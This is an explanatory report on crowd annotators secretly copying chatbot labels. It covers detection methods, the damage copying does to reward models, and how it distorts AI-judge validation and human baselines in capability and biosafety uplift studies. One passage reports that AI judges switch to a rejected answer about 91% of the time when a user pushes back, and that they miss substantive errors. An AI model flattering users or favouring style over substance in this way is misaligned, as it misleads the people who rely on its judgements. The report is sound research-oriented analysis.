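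| Pair | Agree on the same task | Agree across tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 82% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Two copyists | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| One of each | 64% | 64% | 0 |

A careful annotator gains nothing when paired with a copyist. If a fifth of the peers are copyists, the careful annotator's average score falls to 0.22, while copyists still score 0. In this idealised case, careful annotators score higher than copyists as long as at least a few of their peers are careful. Someone who does half the tasks carefully and copies the other half scores about half as much as a fully careful annotator.

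### The test on preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had rated each pair on a five-point scale. Each annotator had rated about 180 pairs.

Since nobody knew which annotators had cheated, if any, the researchers simulated cheaters. They replaced up to a fifth of the annotators with simulated ones who copied the answers of GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, up to another fifth with ones who answered at random, and up to another fifth with ones who nearly always gave the most common answer. They then scored everyone and measured how well the scores separated the simulated cheaters from the real annotators.

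The measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real annotator has a higher score than a randomly chosen cheater. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 0.85, while four alternatives, including simple agreement and Dawid-Skene, got between 0.65 and 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, the AUC was at most 0.77 for the new method and at most 0.45 for each alternative, which means the alternatives ranked cheaters above real annotators more often than not.

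An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify dismissing anyone. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of careful annotators catches only about 43% of cheaters. If 200 of 1,000 annotators cheat, the buyer would flag about 86 cheaters and 40 careful people. Some of the detector's apparent errors may be correct, because a few of the original annotators may really have cheated. A buyer could more safely use the scores to compare whole batches of labels, or to choose whose work to examine, than to fire people.

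The new method's advantage also depended on which model the cheaters copied. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with copies from four weaker models. Dawid-Skene did as well as the new method or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 against the new method's 0.91 to 0.93. Weak models probably disagree with people so often that anyone who copies them looks like an ordinary bad annotator. In a separate test, annotators had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. With copies from GPT-4, the new method's AUC was only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than that of the best alternative.

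### Where the method breaks down

Real copyists don't score exactly zero. Two copies of GPT-4's answers still agreed with each other after the researchers had sorted the comparisons by a third set of GPT-4 answers, perhaps because a single verdict doesn't capture all the detail in a model's preferences. On the preference data, this remaining agreement was 0.26 on the paper's scale between two GPT-4 copyists, slightly higher than the 0.23 between two people. The method still worked because at most a fifth of the annotators were copyists, so most of their peers were not copying. If most people in a market copied a strong model, the copyists might again outscore the careful annotators.

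The buyer also has to guess which chatbot people are copying. If the guess is wrong, much of the copyists' agreement remains unexplained and they get credit for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator against several models and keeping the lowest result, which worked well when cheaters chose at random between two models. Written work could help the buyer narrow down the list, because an annotator who pastes in explanations may reveal which company's chatbot also produced the labels. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

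All the models in the experiment are old, and better ones may undermine the method. It relies on careful annotators agreeing about things the AI fails to predict, and a better AI leaves fewer of those. Suppose the AI in the example improves, so that when it prefers A, most people also prefer A in 95% of cases instead of 70%. Careful annotators are as accurate as before and still agree on 82% of tasks, but they now agree across different tasks 76% of the time, so their score drops from 0.27 to 0.06. Chance can easily move a score by 0.04 over 180 comparisons, so the buyer would need far more labels from each annotator to tell careful work from copying. Copied labels would also do less harm, at least to a buyer who only wants to know what most people prefer.

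The method also has difficulty with annotators who combine their own judgement with the chatbot's. It can handle people who copy some tasks and do others properly, but Zhang and colleagues prove that some ways of blending the two on the same task can earn more than honest work. One example is answering "yes" whenever either the annotator or the chatbot would say yes. They consider such strategies complicated and unlikely. That may be true of their example, but reading the chatbot's verdict first and overruling it when it seems wrong is simple and likely, and many annotators may already work that way. The theory doesn't guarantee how these annotators will score, and buyers may disagree about whether they are cheating.

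Finally, the method works badly where people's tastes differ. Suppose 60% of people prefer A on half of the comparisons in a group, and 60% prefer B on the other half. Two honest annotators then agree 52% of the time on the same task and 50% across tasks, for a score of 0.02, which is almost the same as a copyist's. Someone whose tastes consistently differ from other people's can score below zero and rank below a copyist. A buyer who wants annotators to apply a fixed standard might accept that, but a buyer trying to learn how opinions vary would be removing the people whose answers are most needed.

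## What copied labels do to a reward model

A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are scattered at random, but far fewer can do harm if they all favour the same kind of answer. Annotators who copy from the same chatbot may make the same mistakes, unlike those who click without reading, whose mistakes are scattered.

### Labels reversed at random

Researchers measure the effect of random error by reversing some of the labels in a preference dataset and training on the result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a small language model to write pairs of answers, either summaries of Reddit posts or replies to chat messages. A much larger reward model, whose choices were treated as correct, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers reversed a share of these choices and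 trained the small model on the resulting labels by direct preference optimisation. They then counted how often the large reward model rated the small model's new answers above the ones it gave before this training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and training on them made the model worse.

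These percentages count reversed labels, and an annotator who chooses at random gets only half of their labels wrong. If all other labels are correct, 60% must be random for 30% to be wrong. A buyer could therefore waste a lot of money on random labels and still get a usable model.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reached a similar conclusion about reward models. They tested four public sets of preference labels and four base models, and judged accuracy to be unaffected until 30–40% of labels were reversed. But in their results, reward models trained with 30% of labels reversed kept only 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model that had been right 70% of the time would be right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

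More recent tests show how much the result depends on the model. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels for dialogue and summaries. Each reward model then chose the best of 20 answers to a prompt, and GPT-5 compared that choice with the language model's ordinary answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the chosen answer won.

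| Base model and task | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

In three of the four rows, the reward model was still clearly useful with 40% of labels reversed. In the remaining row, the answer it scored highest lost more often than it won, so the developer would have done better without the model. The original labels already contained mistakes, so the true error rates were higher than those in the column headings.

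### Damage that accuracy hides

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, with some labels reversed, and found that moderate amounts of random error barely changed accuracy. For the smaller of two models, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

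The average gap between the scores of the winning and losing answers shrank much faster than accuracy did. It halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Shen and colleagues had identified why accuracy falls more slowly. Random errors move the reward model's predicted probabilities towards 50% but seldom past it, and accuracy depends only on which side of 50% they fall.

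Smaller gaps would do little harm if they all shrank in proportion, because the same answers would still score higher. But Wu also found that reversing 10% of the labels changed which answer the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test comparisons. Accuracy fell by less than one point because nearly as many choices changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

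Random errors also made the scores depend more on answer length, a superficial feature. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Annotators who choose at random don't favor long answers, so the stronger correlation came from the training and the rest of the data.

Developers can't detect the problem from the reward model's own scores either. Wu had reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers, then judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. A model trained with half the labels reversed chose answers that were no better than random picks, yet its top score rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, as a sound model's would.

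### When the errors all favour one answer

Here is an invented example of errors that lean one way. Suppose annotators compare many pairs of answers in which A is long and confident, and B is short and expresses some doubt. Careful annotators prefer B 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts B's score above A's by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39.

If coin tosses replace 40% of the labels, B still wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. If annotators instead copy 40% of the labels from an AI that always picks A, B wins only 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

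| Labels | B wins | Score of B minus score of A |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| 40% coin tosses | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% copied from an AI that always picks A | 48% | −0.08 |

Copied labels reverse the preference once they make up more than 37.5% of the total. At exactly 37.5%, the answer that careful annotators prefer gets 0.625 × 80% = 50% of the labels. Above that, the developer trains its chatbot to give answers that most careful annotators disliked. Coin tosses weaken the preference but can never reverse it, however many there are, because they only pull the result towards 50%. (The 37.5% threshold is close to the 38% at which careful annotators leave the market in the pricing example, but only by coincidence.)

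A weaker preference takes fewer copied labels to reverse. If careful annotators prefer B 60% of the time, a copying rate of 17% is enough, and if they prefer it 55% of the time, 9% is enough. At a rate of 1%, about the share of Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT, only preferences within about half a percentage point of 50% would reverse. At 9%, the 80% preference would not reverse, but its score gap would fall from 1.39 to 0.98.

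Even when annotators copy few labels overall, copying can reverse the preference on one topic. Suppose they copy 5% of all labels, but only on questions about tax, which make up a tenth of the comparisons. Half the tax labels are then copies, and B wins 40% of the tax comparisons instead of 80%. Such clustering is plausible because a few people do most of the copying and workers on Prolific used AI more for longer tasks.

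The example also assumes the worst case, in which the AI never picks B. If it picked B 20% of the time, half the labels would have to be copies before the preference reversed. If it picked B at least half the time, the preference would never reverse. If it picked B 95% of the time, copying 40% of the labels would raise B's share to 86% and the score gap to 1.82. The reward model would then overstate people's preference for B and give less weight to the minority who prefer A.

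Hiring more annotators per comparison helps only against random error. With three annotators and a majority vote, B's share in the coin-toss case rises from 68% to 76%, closer to the careful annotators' 80%. In the copying case it falls from 48% to 47%.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared how random and one-sided label errors affect a real model. They reversed some labels in a public Anthropic dataset, either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers won too often. They trained the model on this data by direct preference optimisation and measured its percentage accuracy on test comparisons.

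| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| According to length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Reversing 10% of labels according to length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. The exact figure for 10% is doubtful, because reversing 20% or 30% should have done more harm but did less. Still, all four length-based results were worse than the worst random one.

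The experiment probably overstates how much a chatbot's preference for long answers would reduce accuracy. Reward models trained on such data already score longer answers higher, so labels that favour length would contradict fewer of the other labels and could strengthen this bias without lowering accuracy much.

### Corrections designed for random error

If errors are random, a developer can partly undo them with the formula used earlier to correct the counts of AI-written summaries for a classifier's mistakes. Both error rates in the formula equal the share of labels reversed. In the coin-toss case, 40% coin tosses reverse 20% of labels, so the formula corrects the observed 68% to (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.20) = 80%, which is the careful annotators' preference rate.

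Wang and colleagues built this correction into the training of reward models. In the worst case in their table, Qwen-3-1.7B on dialogue with 40% of labels reversed, the correction raised the win rate from 43.9% to 58.2%. Developers rarely know the true error rate, but the researchers proved that guessing too high does no harm if each comparison has an answer that everyone would prefer when nobody makes mistakes. Where tastes differ, a high guess makes the majority look larger than it is. In the coin-toss case, a guess of 30% would turn an 80% preference into 95%.

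The correction moves the estimate further from the truth when the errors come from copying. If a developer sees B win 48% of the time and assumes that 20% of labels were reversed at random, the corrected estimate is (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 47%. The true figure is 80%.

Cho and colleagues found the same danger with Dr. DPO, a method other researchers had designed to withstand wrong labels. It beat ordinary training at every rate of random error, but when 20% or more of the labels were reversed according to length, its accuracy fell to between 45% and 49%, worse than both ordinary training and chance. Cho and colleagues' own method, which gives less weight to labels whose influence on the model looks unstable, did better, but its accuracy still fell to 52% when 40% of labels were reversed this way.

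Gao and colleagues found that errors did similar harm whether they were spread evenly or fell mostly on close calls. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. These results are compatible because the labels on close calls in Gao and colleagues' simulation were at worst random, wrong half the time. Wu reversed every label on the close calls, so the reward model learned a consistent rule that was wrong. Labels copied from an AI that consistently disagreed with people on close calls would have a similar effect, and annotators may be especially tempted to copy those labels because close calls take the longest to judge.

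### How far AI choices lean

How often an AI disagrees with people is a poor guide to how much harm its labels do. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates for preference labels. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, human labels were wrong in 19–37% of cases and AI labels in 15–34%. An AI that is wrong about as often as people does extra harm only when many copies of it make the same mistakes.

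*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first.

The preference for the first answer is the easiest bias to deal with. If the task page shows the two answers in random order, each comes first half the time, and the bias becomes random error. Random order doesn't fix a preference for longer answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

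The preference for similar models matters less when both answers come from the developer's own model, as they often do in RLHF. But one answer may still read more like the copier's chatbot and so be chosen more often. The developer would then be unintentionally training its model towards another company's style.

The way annotators ask can also affect the chatbot's verdict. Wu had 15 models compare answers, then told each model that the answer it had rejected was much better and that it should reconsider. Across the 13 models he tested correctly, the median rate of switching to the rejected answer was 91%. An annotator who pastes in two answers and adds "I think A is better" may therefore get back their own hasty first impression with a good argument for it. Such labels would depend less on the chatbot's preferences and more on whatever appeals to a hurried reader. Several of the models Wu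 tested are small or old, and newer ones may switch less often.

The effects of copying are easier to see in written work. In the 2023 study of medical summaries on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-written summaries kept 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for human ones. The AI-written summaries were also more alike, with a sameness score of 46% against 27%. A buyer of example answers therefore gets better work from copiers by the first measure, but also less variety, and a chatbot trained on the examples may learn one way of writing instead of several.

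### Annotators who read the AI's answer first

Some annotators consult a chatbot and then decide for themselves, but its suggestions may still affect their choices. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how large this effect is. They hired 410 annotators to mark which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family, appeared in quotations from community meetings. Five people judged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

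The overlap between the group's themes and GPT-4's was 40% when annotators worked alone and 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first. Telling them the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Llama's suggestions raised the overlap less, to 65%. The share of cases in which all five annotators agreed with a suggestion rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. People with suggestions took no less time, did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, and felt more confident. They may often have accepted a suggestion because it was reasonable, even though they would not have thought of it themselves.

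The effect on the results could still be large. People found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 quotations when they worked alone, and in 19 when they were shown GPT-4's suggestions. If annotators respond to suggested preferences in the same way, their labels will shift towards the chatbot's preferences even when nobody copies outright. The shift is probably smaller for preference labels, because annotators are less likely to overlook one of two answers than one of 20 themes. But it may be larger when both answers seem reasonable.

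### Strong reward models from AI labels

AI labels can still be useful for training. The best example is a family of reward models from Skywork AI, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the Liu and colleagues who modelled annotation contracts). Most of the labels came from AI or from public datasets that AI had filtered. At release, the best model that used only the filtered data had 8 billion parameters. It beat every other open reward model on seven standard tests, including models almost nine times its size.

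The Skywork team began with a small set of comparisons that people had labelled under strict rules. AI models labelled many more, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong. People and AI models then labelled some of these, and the team repeated the cycle. After eight rounds, the team used only AI and the reward models to filter tens of millions of further comparisons.

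Human work mattered more than its small share of the labels suggests. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with AI alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with people improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI models relevant human-labelled examples increased the gain from their filtering by 0.9 points. AI judges have become much better since 2025, so AI filtering alone might improve the score more today.

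The human annotators were allowed to use search engines and chatbots, which complicates the comparison. The rules required them to make the final decision themselves and banned them from relying fully on AI. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed improved it by 1.1 points, and those who could use all the tools improved it by 3.2. The three groups of data differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the 0.4-point gain may mean nothing, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to dismiss.

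Skywork's best human labels were therefore AI-assisted. A buyer that bans every use of AI, including translation tools, may be paying for worse labels than it could get. The ban may still be justified if the buyer cannot tell an annotator who checks facts with a chatbot from one who copies the chatbot's label.

Even weak AI labels can improve a model. In one of Xia and colleagues' experiments, most of the labels came from a small AI model that agreed only 62% of the time with a much larger model standing in for people. The trained model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 72% of the time, up from 48% before preference training. When the large model supplied all the labels, the figure was 84%. The large model also judged the results, so the experiment shows how well training recovered that model's preferences. People's preferences may be harder to recover.

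### How stable careful labels are

Copied labels replace human judgements that are not very stable themselves. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. On 4 of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the switch, the participant praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

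This is strong evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their choices are unreliable. The page showed one answer at a time, without a letter to identify it, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some who hadn't noticed the switch still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The more worrying result for a buyer is that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

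*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistent the scores are in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. In about 20% of pairs of prompts that meant much the same thing, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that others arise because people often have no settled opinion and produce one when asked, or understand a word such as "helpful" in different ways.

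People can also make mistakes in the same direction. In an experiment that Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. A buyer should therefore expect some shared bias even in labels from careful people.

If human labels are inconsistent, even one that took ten careful minutes is worth less than the price paid for it, so the gap in value between careful and copied work is smaller. But if the inconsistency is mostly random, the buyer can reduce it by asking more people. This doesn't remove a bias that they all get from the same chatbot.

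### When the buyer does not know

A developer that openly uses AI feedback can limit the AI's biases by picking a strong model, showing the answers in random order and combining the verdicts of several models, as the Skywork team did. A copier has no reason to take these precautions.

The developer can also measure the bias in an AI's labels and subtract it. Xia and colleagues do this with a small set of comparisons that have both a human and an AI label. They measure how much the training error on this set changes when the human labels replace the AI ones, then adjust the error on the much larger AI-labelled set by that amount. In a simulation where 40% of the AI labels were wrong, ordinary training on the mixed labels gave a win rate of 55% on dialogue, and the corrected method gave 67%. Training on only the original human labels gave 68%. The researchers say that simply adding some human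 labels to a large AI-labelled set does not generally remove the bias.

Covert copying undermines this method because some of the "human" labels are really the AI's. Suppose a developer's AI always picks A, while careful annotators prefer B 80% of the time. If the annotators judge every comparison themselves, the correction raises the estimate for B from 0% to 80%. If they copy 40% of their labels from the same AI, the correction raises it only to 48%, and the developer trains its chatbot to prefer A. The AI would also seem to agree with people more than it does, so the developer might buy even fewer human labels.

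The developer can still apply the method if it has a few labels it trusts. Its own staff could relabel a random sample of what it bought, and it could treat the whole purchase as the biased source. It would not need to know which labels were copied or from which chatbot, because the sample shows the average error directly. But the more copying there is, the less the purchased labels add to the staff's own. The sample would also have to cover each important kind of question, or it could miss a cluster such as the tax comparisons.

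We know less about how much damage covert copying has done in practice. Gao, Shen, Wu, Cho, Wang, Xia and their colleagues knew which labels were wrong or came from an AI, because they had created those labels themselves. None of their experiments trained a model on labels that annotators had secretly copied. Such labels might do less harm than those from the invented AI that always picks A, because annotators use several chatbots whose biases may partly cancel out. But they might do more harm than random errors at the same rate, because they are concentrated among particular annotators and tasks.

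A direct test looks feasible. Researchers could use annotators' ChatGPT histories to find copied preference labels, as Sehgal and colleagues did for survey answers. They could then have trusted people relabel those comparisons, and train one reward model with the copied labels and another with the replacements.

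## What copied labels do to evaluations

To find out whether a reward model has learned something wrong from copied labels, developers usually have to ask more people when the answers are open-ended. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls comparison with human responses the "gold standard" for testing how models handle moral questions. If annotators copy the test labels too, the test can miss errors caused by copied training labels.

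In the earlier example, careful annotators preferred short, doubtful answers to long, confident ones 80% of the time. But when annotators copied 40% of the labels from an AI that always picked the long answer, the short answers won only 48% of comparisons. A developer that trains on such labels gets a chatbot that writes long, confident answers. Suppose the developer then compares the new chatbot with the old one, which writes short answers, and annotators again copy 40% of the labels from the same AI. The new chatbot wins 52% of the comparisons, so the developer releases it, even though careful annotators would have preferred the old one 80% of the time.

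Developers and researchers use human judgements to rank models, to check AI judges, and to show how well people do on the same tasks. Copied labels move each of these results in a different direction.

### Ratings that rank models

In a ranking test, annotators compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. If some annotators copy their choices from a chatbot, the results shift towards the model that the chatbot picks more, which is often one that writes like it. Copying most easily reverses close contests. Suppose careful people choose model A over model B 55% of the time, and the chatbot chooses A 35% of the time. If annotators copy 30% of the labels, A wins 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 35% = 49% of the comparisons and falls behind B.

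Studies that compare AI writing with human writing are especially vulnerable to labels copied from a chatbot, because the chatbot may favour the AI writing. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 161 people on Prolific rated advice from both sources. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, told raters not to use outside tools, and planned to exclude anyone who spent under 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. A detector found very little AI text in the raters' written comments, but this is only weak evidence that the ratings were their own, because ratings contain no text to check.

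Another common precaution is to repeat the analysis without the suspicious participants. In an experiment on how chatbots persuade people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used Pangram to check what 1,500 participants had written, mostly in their conversations with the chatbot. Pangram flagged 92 participants (6.1%). Excluding them did not change the conclusions, and one measured effect became slightly larger.

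Some researchers keep AI-generated answers in their data. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed such answers in their own studies, 25 had excluded them, while six had kept some without treating them differently from the rest. The survey covers all kinds of studies, so it doesn't show how often researchers keep these answers in tests of models.

### Labels that check an AI judge

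An AI judge is a model that compares or scores answers in place of people. It is much cheaper than hiring annotators, but someone has to check that it judges as people would. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) had AI models repeat 27 annotation tasks and found that their performance varied widely. It argued that researchers must always check AI labels against a sample of high-quality human labels. If annotators copied some of those human labels from an AI, the check partly compares one AI with another.

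Here is an invented example. An AI judge agrees with careful people on 70% of items. Annotators copied 30% of the "human" labels from a similar model, and the judge agrees with those labels 95% of the time. The measured agreement is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%

The judge now looks 7.5 points better, though it has not improved. If the developer had decided to replace its annotators with any judge that reached 75%, this one would pass.

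Copying can also lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a second judge, from a different model family, agrees with careful people 75% of the time and with the copied labels 75% of the time.

| Share of labels copied | Measured agreement, first judge | Measured agreement, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 75% |

Once annotators copy more than 20% of the labels, the worse judge comes out ahead.

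Even careful annotators disagree, so developers often ask whether a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons after an hour's training. Two students gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) only 59% of the time. Comparing a judge's agreement with human agreement is sensible, but copied labels distort this comparison too. Suppose two careful people agree 72% of the time, slightly more often than the first judge agrees with either of them. If 30% of labels are copied, agreement between annotators rises only to about 73%, because most pairs of labels still include at least one careful one. The judge's agreement with annotators rises to 77.5%, so it seems to match people better than they match each other, and a developer could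 see that as a good reason to stop paying annotators.

The example assumes the judge agrees with the copiers' chatbot more often than with people. If it agreed with the chatbot only 60% of the time, copying would lower the measured agreement to 67%. But models do tend to give similar labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI models generally agreed with each other more than the students agreed with each other, and that the models' labels correlated only moderately with the students' preferences.

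Schroeder and colleagues measured the inflation directly in their experiment on quotations from community meetings. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. For one theme, about trust in community organisations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. These annotators were reviewing suggestions the researchers had given them, so outright copying could inflate scores even more.

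Labels copied from one company's model can also inflate the score of another company's model. Llama scored 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. A developer testing Llama could therefore get an inflated score even if its annotators had used ChatGPT rather than Llama.

The same problem arises when researchers test whether AI can predict or imitate people's decisions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models' choices with those of human participants. It excluded participants who pasted in an answer or whose keystroke count exactly matched the length of their text, which suggests they never corrected a mistake. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) looked at participants who typed implausibly fast and found four whose text was clearly AI-like.

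### Faults that AI judges miss

Inflated agreement matters most if AI judges have faults that careful people would have revealed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found one such fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, plant an error in each, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. The same model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without.

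A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged which revision was better. It preferred the version made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Preferring the version made without feedback could be reasonable where both had fixed the error, but in the 205 cases where only the version made with feedback had fixed it, the judge chose correctly just 54.6% of the time.

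The judge could recognise the planted errors, choosing the original answer over an otherwise almost identical faulty one at least 96% of the time. Its accuracy fell when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards stylistic changes.

Models also seem to have trouble judging errors they cannot fix on their own. Gemini 3 Flash judged a much smaller model's revisions correctly 87.7% of the time when Gemini had fixed the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had fixed the error only with feedback. Annotators who copy from a chatbot similar to the judge would probably miss many of the same errors. Their labels would then agree with the judge in the cases where a careful person would be most likely to overrule it.

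When the small model did the revising in the test with planted errors, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the versions made with feedback, probably because errors that were hard for the small model were easy for a much stronger judge. An AI gave the feedback in that test, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with complaints that real users had made in conversations. The judge did even worse with Gemini 3 Flash's revisions this time, choosing correctly in only 34% of the cases where feedback had made the difference. That figure is less reliable because the AI that decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint often disagreed with a human check. Its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24 out of 1 for the real complaints, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

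The researchers had hoped to have people compare the revisions too, but a small trial showed that this was too difficult because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. Annotators who are paid to make such comparisons anyway have a strong temptation to copy, and even honest labels may be poor.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test designed for AI. If participants secretly use AI, their scores move towards the AI's, which narrows the measured gap between people and AI, whichever is ahead. When *ARC-AGI-3*, a test made up of small puzzle games, was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A participant who let a chatbot play would have lowered the human baseline and made the models look better by comparison. Models have become much better at these games since then, so the same cheating could now have a different effect.

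AI use can distort human baselines for time as well as accuracy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research group METR, rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It averages the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, which for three times is the cube root of their product. If three people each take four hours, the task counts as four hours long. If one of them uses AI and finishes in one hour, the length drops to the cube root of 4 × 4 × 1, or about 2.5 hours. A model that can only just manage the task then gets credit for 2.5 hours of work instead of four.

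METR paid bonuses for success and speed, which gave participants a reason to cheat, but it recorded their screens and voices and reviewed the recordings. It kept 286 of about 460 attempts after removing those that failed or had other problems, such as participants using banned AI tools. METR let participants use AI on another set of tasks, and acknowledges in the paper that this may have raised the human scores.

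Some newer baselines openly include AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 experienced fact-checkers through Prolific and let them use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Their scores show how well people do with AI available, so it would be wrong to quote them as the scores of unaided people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state who the participants were, how they were recruited and which tools they were allowed to use. These details don't show whether participants followed the rules.

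Secret AI use is especially worrying in safety tests that compare people with and without AI, because cheating in the group without AI can make a dangerous model look safer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Suppose the true scores in such a study are 40% with AI and 10% with only the internet. If a fifth of the internet-only group secretly use AI and also score 40%, that group's average rises to 16%, and the AI group appears to be two and a half times as accurate instead of four.

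The researchers logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked in person for hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Even so, some people might use AI to save effort.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of this kind. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug except from the researchers, whereas anyone with the internet can get AI. The experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers could exclude their data.

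### The cost of a trusted test

A test needs far fewer labels than training does, so a developer can supervise people it knows as they make them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a test made this way, in which participants attended 515 sessions of 90 minutes in a conference room, with up to 34 people at a time. Participants received $115–150 a session, or $59,000–77,000 in total, plus $5 for each task they solved.

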